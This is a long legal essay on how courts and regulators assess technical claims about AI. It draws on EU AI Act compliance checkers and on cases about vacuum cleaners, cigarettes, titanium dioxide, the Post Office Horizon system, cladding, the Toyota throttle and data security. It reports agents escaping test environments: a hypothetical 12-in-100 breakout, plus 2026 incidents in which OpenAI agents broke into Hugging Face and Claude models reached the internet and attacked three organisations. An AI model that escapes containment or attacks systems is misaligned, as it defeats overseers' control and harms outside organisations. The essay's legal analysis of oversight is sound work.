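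Two competent laboratories can disagree by chance about whether an AI system meets a standard. Suppose a technical standard required a melanoma app to find at least 80% of melanomas in a test, and the app's true rate was 82%. If two laboratories each tested it on a different random group of 100 patients with melanoma, each would pass it about 75% of the time, and they would disagree about 38% of the time. With 1,000 patients each, they would disagree only about 9% of the time.

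Bisconti and Galisai suggest that technical standards should define how much variation is acceptable and require laboratories to report confidence intervals. That would help a court see whether two reports that seem to conflict actually do.

Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the law. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help developers find out which parts of the Act apply to them. One tool asked whether a system performed real-time biometric identification and, if so, classed it as prohibited. Another asked about real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to what the Act bans. The stadium company could easily get opposite answers from the two tools.

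A tool could also give inconsistent answers. Given the same prompt, one chatbot classed a system as prohibited when running on the older model GPT-4o and correctly as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right that time, but a developer could push for a more convenient answer in the same way.

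The tools were weakest on the requirements most likely to be disputed in court. Ten of the 12 covered the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but only four covered Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the Commission's own checker was not one of them. Tao and colleagues also analysed 48 reports from eight of the tools and found that, on average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedging word or phrase. Some caution was appropriate, because the answer can depend on facts the tool does not have, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact.

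These are mostly free screening tools, and Tao and colleagues did not measure how often the tools agreed. Notified bodies should do better because they have trained staff and see far more of the evidence. Still, a report from one of these tools would be very weak evidence of compliance if a developer offered it in court.

Assessors can also agree and still be wrong if they all read the same misleading documents. De Cooman gives the example of breast implants sold with a CE mark. EU law required medical-grade silicone, but the maker used industrial silicone, and a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the product. According to De Cooman, 40,000 women were affected in France and 400,000 worldwide, and certification mainly means checking that the required documents are in place. An AI developer could mislead an assessor in the same way, for example by submitting test results from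 a better version of the system than the one it sells.

### Can anyone certify that a system respects people's rights?

The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Gornet and Maxwell argue that certification cannot protect fundamental rights, because whether someone's rights were violated depends so much on the circumstances that a judge has to decide. A technical standard can reasonably specify how long a door must resist fire, but in their view a fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which no law would accept.

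They add that choosing a measure of fairness is already a choice about rights. COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders would commit new crimes, treated black defendants unfairly by one measure and fairly by another, and many such measures cannot all be satisfied together. Averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose a face-matching system wrongly matches 0.1% of people in each of four equally large groups and 1% in a fifth. Its average error rate is 0.28%, so a certificate based on the average would rate it as fair as a system that wrongly matches 0.28% of people in every group.

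Gornet and Maxwell think technical standards can help by defining the measures, setting out how to test for them and requiring developers to publish the results, so that regulators and judges have information they can use. But the notified bodies' accreditation covers their technical competence and impartiality, and is little evidence that they understand discrimination law.

The best reply is that a technical standard for one kind of product can set thresholds that a general one cannot, such as a minimum recall for melanoma apps. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard for clinical software could also require the software's confidence estimates to be equally reliable for specified demographic groups. That requirement would protect patients from unequal treatment before anyone was hurt, whereas a judge usually hears a case only afterwards. Because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable,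 a patient or a regulator could still argue that the software discriminated.

The reply works best where everyone wants the same thing from a system. All patients want their cancers found, so a large difference between groups is a fault whatever the explanation. Hiring is harder, because employers are allowed to prefer some applicants to others. A technical standard could require the developer of the supermarket chain's ranking system to report how it treats people with career gaps, and how many of them are women. If the figures showed that women lost out, a court would still have to decide whether the chain had a good enough reason to count career gaps against them.

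## Will courts overrule a regulator or a standards body on a technical test?

A company that thinks a regulator has misjudged its product can usually challenge the decision in court, but judges rarely redo the assessment from scratch. The standard of review determines how much of the regulator's work they redo, and it depends on whether the company disputes the law, the science or the size of a fine.

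### How closely courts look

EU judges decide for themselves what a law means. When a regulator's decision rests on a complex scientific or technical assessment, they look instead for a "manifest error", which is roughly a mistake so obvious that the assessment cannot be upheld. They also check that the regulator considered the relevant facts and gave reasons, but they may not replace its assessment with their own.

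Judges have more power over fines, because the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. Suppose the Commission fines a developer €900 million, the maximum of 3% of its €30 billion yearly sales, for evaluating a model badly. The judges might find no manifest error in the Commission's view of the evaluation and still cut the fine to €300 million because they consider the violation less serious than the Commission did.

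American courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency usually passes this test if it considered the important aspects of the problem and explained its choice. Until 2024, courts also had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now interpret the statute themselves.

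The change may matter less for open-ended clauses. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency, and gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that do so. If Congress told an agency to require "appropriate" testing of face-matching systems, and the agency required a night test, a judge would first decide how much freedom the word gives the agency. If a night test fell within that freedom, the judge would only ask whether the agency had chosen it sensibly.

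In three EU disputes, challengers complained that an official test or calculation did not match reality. Two succeeded, but the judges did not have to settle the scientific argument in either case.

### An empty vacuum cleaner

Dyson, a British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, challenged the energy label that the European Commission designed for vacuum cleaners in 2013. The directive behind the label was meant to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use", but the Commission's test measured it with an empty dust container. Dyson argued that this misled buyers, because a cleaner can lose suction and use more energy as it fills up (*Dyson v Commission*, General Court of the European Union, 2018). Manufacturers also had no incentive to design cleaners that avoided this problem, since the test could not detect it.

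Dyson lost at first in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, which treated its complaint as an allegation of manifest error. According to the court's *Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), the company had failed to show that more reliable, accurate and reproducible tests existed.

In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the lower court had answered the wrong question. Dyson had argued that the directive gave the Commission no power to choose an empty-container test, which was a question of law. The Court of Justice read "during use" to mean actual conditions of use, so the Commission had to use a test that filled the container to some level and gave scientifically valid results.

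The case went back to the General Court, which had little left to decide. The test used an empty container, so it failed. In November 2018 the court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on that test.

The judges never decided whether a good test with dust existed, although the two sides had argued about it at length. The Commission relied on CENELEC studies, all of which had concluded that only tests with an empty container gave results that different laboratories could compare. Dyson replied that laboratories had already confirmed that a test with dust was reproducible. The judges wrote that if no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could propose changing the directive.

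Dyson's argument about the quality of the test failed, but it won on the meaning of the words "during use". Someone challenging a test for AI systems would therefore look for similar wording in the AI Act, such as Article 15's "environment in which the system operates". A technical standard that let developers test outdoor cameras only in daylight could be challenged on that wording. But "appropriate level", in the same article, is much vaguer than "during use", and the Commission would say that choosing the test conditions was a technical judgment.

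### Cigarettes with open filter holes

The Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation made a complaint very similar to Dyson's, and lost. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air. The ISO test leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them when they hold a cigarette. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that when the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar.

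In 2018 the foundation asked the Dutch authorities to have the cigarettes taken off the market. They refused, and the foundation went to court, arguing that laboratories should use another method, Canadian Intense. The Rotterdam District Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) describes a ruling that the directive made the ISO methods compulsory and was valid. The judges refused to test its validity against the studies that the Dutch court had mentioned, because all of them were published after the EU adopted the directive in April 2014. They also held that the tobacco industry's participation in ISO's work did not make the directive invalid. But the ISO standards had not been published in the Official Journal, so they bound companies that could obtain them but not the general public. If the foundation was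 not bound, the Dutch court could consider whether another method better measured what a cigarette emits when someone smokes it as intended.

The Rotterdam court then ruled for the foundation, finding that the ISO method did not sufficiently account for blocked holes. The authorities appealed, and the Dutch appeal court referred further questions to the EU Court of Justice.

In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* that people who have had access to the official text of the ISO standards cannot insist on another method merely because the Official Journal did not publish the standards. The foundation in the case had seen the text, so it can check whether cigarettes pass the ISO test, but it cannot use the Canadian Intense method to have them withdrawn.

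The two cases came out differently because different bodies chose the tests. For the vacuum cleaner label, the EU's legislators had described the label's purpose and left the test to the Commission, so the judges could compare the test with that purpose. For cigarettes, the legislators had written the test into the directive, and the judges would not let a national court substitute a better one. The AI Act's articles on accuracy, robustness and human oversight name no test, which leaves more room for a challenge like Dyson's. A later amendment that prescribed a particular benchmark would make such a challenge much harder, even if the benchmark were poor.

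### One study of a white pigment

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2019 the European Commission, following the advice of a committee of the European Chemicals Agency, classified some powdered forms of it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Under the legal criteria, the classification had to rest on reliable studies, and the substance had to have the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

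Much of the case depended on a single study, the Heinrich study, which had found lung tumours. Its results were useful only if the tumours could not be explained by the lungs being overloaded with dust. To check this, the committee had to calculate the dust's volume, which is its mass divided by its density. It used the density of a single particle. But the particles tend to clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than a single particle. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill twice the space, and lungs that had not seemed overloaded might have been.

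The General Court accepted the companies' argument in 2022, found a manifest error and annulled the classification. France and the Commission appealed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) reports that the lower court's decision stood even though that court had gone too far. The judges should not have made their own scientific assessment of which density was right, but they were entitled to find that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm article that welcomes the outcome for industry, quotes the Court's finding that regulators must show they "actually exercised their discretion". The committee's opinion contained nothing to show that it had considered clumping before deciding to use the single-particle density, and scientific uncertainty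 about clumping did not excuse this omission.

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, would have been more lenient. She thought that the committee knew about clumping but had explained itself poorly, which did not prove it had ignored the issue. "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists," she wrote, though she thought judges could still annul a choice that was scientifically impossible. Fieldfisher fairly objects that a company would find this nearly impossible to prove. Under her test, a regulator could pick any defensible number without giving a reason, and nobody could tell whether it had considered the alternatives.

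The Court's own approach also relies on some science. To call clumping a relevant factor, the judges had to accept that clumps take up more space and that the space mattered to the study. Both points were well established and easy to follow. Judges may find it much harder to tell an important omission from a trivial one in a new kind of safety evaluation.

The Court did not decide whether the powder causes cancer, what density the committee should have used, or what "intrinsic property" means.

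A challenge to a finding about an AI model could go the same way. For example, the Commission's AI Office might run an agent 100 times in a closed test environment, see it break out 12 times, and conclude that the developer has failed to control the risk. The developer might reply that the AI Office had switched off the monitoring that the developer uses in practice. A court could check whether the AI Office had dealt with this objection, but it probably would not estimate how often the agent would escape with monitoring on. If the AI Office had ignored the objection, the developer would have a good chance of getting the decision annulled. If it had explained in its decision why the monitoring made little difference, the decision would probably stand, even if the judges found the developer's expert more convincing.

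Even if a challenge succeeds on this ground, the AI Office could repeat the test with monitoring on, write a fuller decision and reach the same conclusion.

### Technical standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice settled part of the question of whether EU courts have any say over standards written by private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish case about building materials. It held that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. If a German and a Spanish court disagreed about what EN 18286 requires of a developer's quality management system, either could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it.

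A court can more easily decide what a clause in a technical standard means than whether the clause is good engineering. The Court mainly expects the Commission to supervise the engineering. In *James Elliott* it referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies and its check of the final text before publication. An opponent of an AI standard would therefore challenge the Commission's decision to publish the reference, since that decision creates the presumption of conformity. Private parties often cannot challenge general EU measures directly in Luxembourg, so a campaign group might have to start in a national court, as the Dutch foundation did.

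The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its own staff review draft AI standards against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For example, the tests in a standard should be reproducible and appropriate, and the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A trial review in February 2025 found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

The vacuum cleaner case suggests that the most reproducible test may not be the most appropriate. Measuring an image classifier on a fixed set of pictures is easy to repeat, like running a vacuum cleaner empty. Hiring people to attack the system however they can is closer to what it will face in use, but two teams will seldom get the same result. A standard that allowed only the fixed pictures might produce consistent results across laboratories and still be open to Dyson's argument.

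An opponent also needs the standard's text. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards and gave two nonprofits access to them (Peterka & Partners, *Judgment of the European Court of Justice (Grand Chamber) C-588/21 P*). The April 2026 cigarette ruling went further for standards that a directive makes compulsory. People must have free access to them, and the EU must bear the cost, even where intellectual property rights protect the text (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the Court had not ruled on whether copyright in standards exists.

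The Commission says the 2024 ruling does not cover draft standards, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It was responding to a 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. The complaint concerned the committee writing the AI standards. The group said that large technology companies dominated the committee's work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the committee's minutes and the names of the organisations its experts work for. The Commission also said that it had no list of the experts' employers, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

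The Commission answered the claim of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an independent expert may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. Even so, the complaint would probably not be enough to defeat a standard in court. In 2022 the Court accepted the tobacco industry's part in writing the cigarette tests, despite a treaty that specifically requires governments to protect tobacco policy from that industry's interests.

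The Ombudsman has since called for more openness. EN 18286 is part of EU law, and courts can interpret it and people can request access to it. On the Commission's reasoning, none of this applies to the drafts on risk management and robustness, although people can comment on them during public consultations.

### The first cases under the AI Act

Two national courts have asked the Court of Justice about the AI Act, in cases C-806/24 and C-245/25. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) reports that both cases concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Smith believes they are the first cases before any EU court to invoke the Act's main provisions directly, and that neither can succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet. A ruling might clarify what a company has to tell a rejected applicant, but it would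 probably do little to settle whether the system that rejected them was accurate or robust.

A dispute about technical safety is more likely to come from the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules against their developers. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), officials can demand technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

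The first serious test of these powers concerns models that escaped from their developers' tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) describes a similar incident with a Gemini model, which Google reported later.

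OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

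On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' most promising defence may be Article 2(8) of the AI Act, not the quality of their test environments. The article exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission's powers cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

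The exemption has limits that the Commission could use. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company was testing a model that it already sold, because the exemption for testing ends when a model goes on the market. It could also argue that developers of the most capable models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, and that a developer who cannot contain a model in a test has not done so. The companies would answer that a general duty cannot override a specific exemption.

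Judges would decide this without deferring to the Commission, because the meaning of an exemption is a question of law, as the meaning of "during use" was in Dyson's case. If the companies won on this point, the court would not have to consider whether their test environments were secure enough. If they lost, they would face the more cautious review that the Court applied to titanium dioxide, and would have to show that the Commission had overlooked something important.

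The Commission could also bring an easier case under Article 101, which allows it to fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to a model. To uphold such a fine, a court would need to know what officials asked for and what the company sent, but it would not have to judge the quality of any safety test.

The vacuum cleaner and titanium dioxide cases each took about five years from the first filing to the final judgment. If the Commission fined a developer in 2027 and the case took as long, the final ruling would come in about 2032, probably long after the developer had retired the model.

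## Have courts applied words like "robust" and "adequate" to other technology?

In the disputes over vacuum cleaners, cigarettes and titanium dioxide, a public body had made the technical decision before the case reached the judges. When a customer or an injured person sues, usually nobody has made that decision, so the court has to apply the open-ended clause itself. English and American courts have done this in cases about accounting software, cladding, a car's throttle and data security.

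### "Robust" accounting software

From 2000, Britain's Post Office made its branches keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to pay the difference if Horizon recorded more cash than they had. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them over such shortfalls. In *Bates v Post Office*, 584 subpostmasters blamed the software. The Post Office replied, as it had for years, that no computer system was perfect but Horizon was "robust".

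Both sides agreed that the court should decide how far Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls". At the 2019 trial, it turned out that they had not agreed what "robust" meant. The judge asked each side for a definition, as he explains in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019). The subpostmasters found the word hard to define and thought it was a public relations term. The Post Office asked for more time, then said the meaning was a matter for experts.

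Fraser looked at how the two computing experts had used the word "robust", though he did not accept that experts decide what words mean. Jason Coyne, for the subpostmasters, had defined robustness as a system's ability to perform correctly in any scenario, including when someone enters invalid data. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, called that definition inadequate. He thought a system could only be robust against a particular risk, such as a power cut or fraud. Fraser found no material difference between their views, and the Post Office eventually said the same. He settled on "the ability of any system to withstand or overcome adverse conditions", which includes managing the risks of faults but does not require perfection.

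Under that definition, the court had to look at how many faults there were, what they did to the accounts and how well the system handled them. Finding one bug was not enough for the subpostmasters to win, and the Post Office could not rely on the point that all software has bugs.

The best evidence came from two sets of Fujitsu's internal records, one of individual incidents and the other, the Known Error Log, of recurring problems. When asked for the Known Error Log, the Post Office's solicitors first questioned whether it existed and called it irrelevant. The Post Office later argued that it did not control the log and that, as far as it knew, nothing in it could affect a branch's accounts. But the records contained remarks such as "this bug has been around for years", which a Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006. Another 5,000 or so entries emerged after the trial ended, too late for either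 expert to study.

The experts compiled a table of 29 suspected bugs from these records. One, named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, affected cash transfers to small outreach branches. It occurred at 88 branches between 2010 and 2015, and nobody identified it for five years. The Post Office had acknowledged two bugs before the lawsuit, and by its closing arguments it accepted 21 of the 29. It mainly disputed whether they had done lasting damage. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No 6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) puts the number that could affect branch accounts at about 30, because some entries covered several bugs. He added that no particular number would make Horizon suddenly reliable or unreliable.

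Fraser also had to decide what counted as part of Horizon. Worden listed 18 "countermeasures" that he thought made it robust. Some were part of the software, such as the ability to restore a database after a failure. Others depended on people, including subpostmasters who noticed odd figures and Post Office staff who corrected the accounts afterwards. Fraser left the people out because the parties had defined Horizon as hardware, software, communications equipment and data centres. He wrote that the lawsuit itself would count as a countermeasure on Worden's approach. The developer of a hiring system will likewise want credit for recruiters who catch its mistakes. That may depend on whether the contract or law covers only the software or also its users.

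The judge, Fraser, did set a number at one point. When subpostmasters disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, 77% of the corrections stood, and Worden thought this showed that the process worked well. Fraser thought that working well would require more than 90%, because subpostmasters had to pay for the errors. Basing a threshold on who is harmed by mistakes is sensible. But Fraser then took the figure to mean that about one in four corrections was wrong, when it covered only disputed corrections. The share of all corrections that were wrong could have been much lower. A court could easily make the same mistake about an AI system if the only available error rate came from decisions that people had appealed.

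Worden also calculated that a typical bug had about two chances in a million of affecting a given subpostmaster's accounts in a given month, so it would take about 50,000 serious bugs to explain the claims. The calculation assumed that bugs affected branches at random and that the claimants were a random sample of subpostmasters. Neither assumption was true, because the Dalmellington bug appears to have affected only outreach branches, and the claimants had sued because they had unexplained shortfalls. Fraser thought the argument amounted to saying that Horizon was "mostly right, most of the time".

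Even a very low error rate would not have helped the Post Office much, because its branches handled about six million transactions a day. One error per million would still have produced about 2,000 errors a year.

The Post Office wanted one answer for the whole life of the system. Fraser gave three.

| Version | In use | Was it robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000–2010 | "Not remotely" |
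| Horizon Online, first form | 2010–February 2017 | "Questionable" |
| Horizon Online, second form | From February 2017 | "Far more robust" than the earlier two |

The experts agreed that Horizon had become more robust partly because the Post Office found bugs in live use and had them fixed. The quality of the 2019 version was therefore no evidence that the 2005 version had been sound. The same reasoning applies to AI products that keep their names while the underlying model changes every few months. When a complaint is about last year's model, a developer can't answer it by testing today's.

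The case settled in the subpostmasters' favour, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). Fraser never ruled on whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss, a question he had left for later trials.

### Walls that "adequately" resist fire

After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the housing company Martlet Homes investigated its buildings. It found fire safety defects in the outer walls of five tower blocks in Gosport, England. The contractor Mulalley had fitted the blocks with the StoTherm Classic insulation system between 2005 and 2008 (Keating Chambers' *Martlet Homes Limited v Mulalley & Co. Limited*, 2022). The system contained combustible expanded polystyrene.

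Mulalley had promised to comply with the building regulations. These required outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position, as the law firm Beale & Co explains. They did not specify how far or how fast a fire could spread before a wall counted as inadequate.

The judge, Stephen Davies, held that the meaning came mainly from the words, and that a wide range of people had to be able to rely on them (JD Supra's *Martlet v Mulalley*). But the words alone could not settle whether polystyrene was acceptable on a tower block. To answer that, he considered whether Mulalley had followed the official guidance, according to *Martlet Homes Ltd v Mulalley & Co Ltd*, a note by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

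Mulalley relied heavily on a 1995 certificate for the system from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products. But by the time of the contract, the Building Research Establishment had published a new edition of BR 135, its report on fire and external insulation. This 2003 edition set criteria for walls in a large-scale fire test, and Mulalley could not show that the system had met them. The contract also required Mulalley to follow the Establishment's reports.

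BCLP's *Cladding and fire safety more reaction to Martlet v Mulalley* explains that Davies found Mulalley had broken the contract by not following the 2003 report. The duty to comply with the regulations was strict, so Martlet did not have to prove carelessness. The surveyors' magazine Built Environment Journal notes that Mulalley was still liable even though builders commonly specified the system at the time. Mulalley argued that much smaller repairs would have been enough, but the court awarded Martlet the full cost of replacing the cladding and of a "waking watch", the patrols that look out for fire until a building is safe.

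The judge could decide what "adequately" required without his own theory of fire safety because the contract referred to one that specialists had already written. Buyers of AI systems can do the same. If the supermarket chain's contract had required testing in line with a named technical standard, the judge could have started with that standard instead of the word "adequately".

A certificate from 1995 became weak evidence once the experts' advice changed in 2003. Advice on AI changes much faster, so an evaluation report could become weak evidence within a year, even if the evaluators did everything right.

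### A throttle and 80,000 broken rules

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs claimed the car had accelerated by itself because of a defect in its electronic throttle control, the system that turns pressure on the accelerator into engine power. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury had to decide whether the car had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous and, if so, whether the defect caused the crash.

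Two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, testified for the plaintiffs. Barr's team had read Toyota's source code, and Koopman criticised the safety design. They described a failure in which a hardware glitch triggers a software bug and a gap in the failsafes lets the problem through. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), both concluded that the system was defective and dangerous.

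Much of Barr's evidence was about how Toyota had written the code. *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article in the electronics magazine EDN, reports that his team found 67 functions that scored as untestable on a common measure of complexity. The team also checked the code against MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing car software in the C programming language. The 1998 edition has 93 required and 34 advisory rules, and the team counted 80,000 violations. Toyota's own coding rules included only 11 of the MISRA-C rules, and the code broke five of those.

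The rules steer programmers away from risky ways of writing code, so none of those violations is in itself a malfunction. Barr used the count to argue that the software probably contained more bugs than anyone had found. Breaking five of its own rules may have hurt Toyota's case more than the 80,000 violations did. Toyota could say it had never promised to follow all of MISRA-C, but it could hardly say that about its internal rules.

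NASA engineers studied Toyota's throttle software before the trial but did not find a specific defect that caused unintended acceleration. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr points out that NASA never ruled the software out, and writes that his own team found such defects.

Finding a defect that could open the throttle does not prove that it did so on the day of the crash. On a mailing list for safety engineers, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, one contributor thought Toyota could answer Barr only by arguing that the defects had not been active during the accident. Others could not find a clear account of what the car's crash recorder showed. The plaintiffs did have physical evidence in 150 feet of skid marks, which, according to slides by Koopman (2014), implied that the throttle was open while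 Bookout was braking.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million for each victim. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled before it did. Barr writes that the jury "went with the software defects", which is probably right, but the jury did not explain which bug it blamed, how much the MISRA-C count mattered or whether it found the skid marks more persuasive than the code. Fraser's judgment gives later courts a definition of "robust" that they can borrow or criticise, whereas the Oklahoma verdict gives them only a result and did not make MISRA-C a legal requirement.

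Another jury could have decided differently. Toyota had won three earlier trials over unintended acceleration, the last on 10 October 2013, two weeks before it lost this one (*Jury Finds Reckless Disregard in Toyota Unintended Acceleration Death*). The verdicts do not contradict each other, because the cases involved different crashes and evidence, but they make it hard for a carmaker to know how good its software has to be. AI developers facing American juries will have the same difficulty.

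### "Reasonable" data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair" business practices, and it has long treated careless data security as one of them. Two companies challenged this in court. Both objected that "reasonable" security was too vague, but only one won.

The first was the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment card details. The FTC sued, alleging failings such as easily guessed passwords and missing firewalls. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case continue, though the FTC still had to prove its allegations. The statute requires companies to weigh likely harm to consumers against the benefits of a practice,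 and the court thought this was enough notice. It said Wyndham should have realised, after the second break-in at the latest, that a court might find its security inadequate.

The FTC brought a case against LabMD, a company that tested patients' samples for cancer, after someone installed a file-sharing program on an office computer and exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. An FTC judge ruled for LabMD, but the agency's commissioners overturned that decision in 2016 (Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*). They ordered the company to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information (Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*).

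In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta cancelled the order. The court was willing to assume that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice, according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), but it objected to the remedy. The order required a complete overhaul of LabMD's security but contained, in the court's words, "precious little about how this is to be accomplished" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018).

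The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying its order. The agency's expert would say a reasonable programme needs some particular measure, and LabMD's expert would say it does not. Since the order did not mention the measure, a court could not fairly punish the company for leaving it out. If the court added it to the order, the two sides would have the same dispute over the next measure, and the court would soon be managing LabMD's computer security.

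The two decisions are consistent because judging past conduct is easier than ordering future conduct. In a case like Wyndham's, the break-ins have already happened, and a court can ask whether the company's firewalls and passwords were good enough against that risk. It has to answer only once, for those facts, without listing everything a secure hotel group would do. But a company under an order needs to know in advance what to do, because disobeying the order can bring heavy penalties.

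A court order is supposed to add something to the law. An order that merely requires one company to be reasonable repeats a duty the company already had and attaches a more serious punishment. That makes vagueness a problem in the FTC's order, even though a law against unfair practices also governs future conduct and is arguably at least as vague. The Atlanta court indicated that a narrower order, such as one to stop employees installing unauthorised programs, could have been enforceable.

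An order that lists specific measures is easy to enforce, but the measures may be out of date before the order expires. In *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, Boshell explains that the FTC had deliberately avoided tying its orders to particular technologies and relied on industry standards that change over time.

If California persuades a court that OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2026 were inadequate, it will still need to propose an order that OpenAI can follow. An order to "maintain adequate safeguards" would have the same weakness as the LabMD order, although the Atlanta decision does not bind a California court. An order to run cybersecurity tests only on machines with no connection to the internet would be much clearer. The nonprofits that want to stop the development of new models are asking for an order that would be clearer still, provided that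 they can define a "new model", but it is also far more drastic, and a judge may find it harder to justify.

### How far the comparison holds

Engineers wrote Horizon and the Camry's throttle software line by line, and other engineers could read the code. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers set during training. It can reject applicants with career gaps even though no programmer wrote an instruction to do so. An expert can read all the code that runs the model and learn very little about whom it will reject.

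*Bookout* is therefore the least useful of these cases for AI. Toyota's software had 80,000 violations of coding rules, but nothing equivalent in an AI model would reveal much about its behaviour. Experts can still examine how the developer worked, for example whether it skipped tests that its own procedures required, as Toyota's programmers broke their company's rules. But this is evidence of carelessness more than of what went wrong in a particular case.

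It is also harder to say what counts as a fault in an AI system. Everyone agreed that Horizon should not have had the Dalmellington bug, but a melanoma app that misses one cancer in ten may be working as well as its developer expected. The dispute is then about whether that error rate was too high, and only Fraser's remark about the 77% comes close to answering that kind of question.

*Bates* is useful for AI cases despite the difference in technology, because Fraser relied far more on records of what Horizon did than on its source code. He defined a bug broadly, as something in a system that produces "an incorrect or unexpected result", and refused to limit the word to errors in code, so a trained model can have bugs in that sense. AI developers keep comparable records, such as incident reports, test results, transcripts of what an AI agent did and messages in which staff discuss a problem.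 The Post Office's long resistance to handing over the Known Error Log is a good reason for claimants to ask for such records early and by name.

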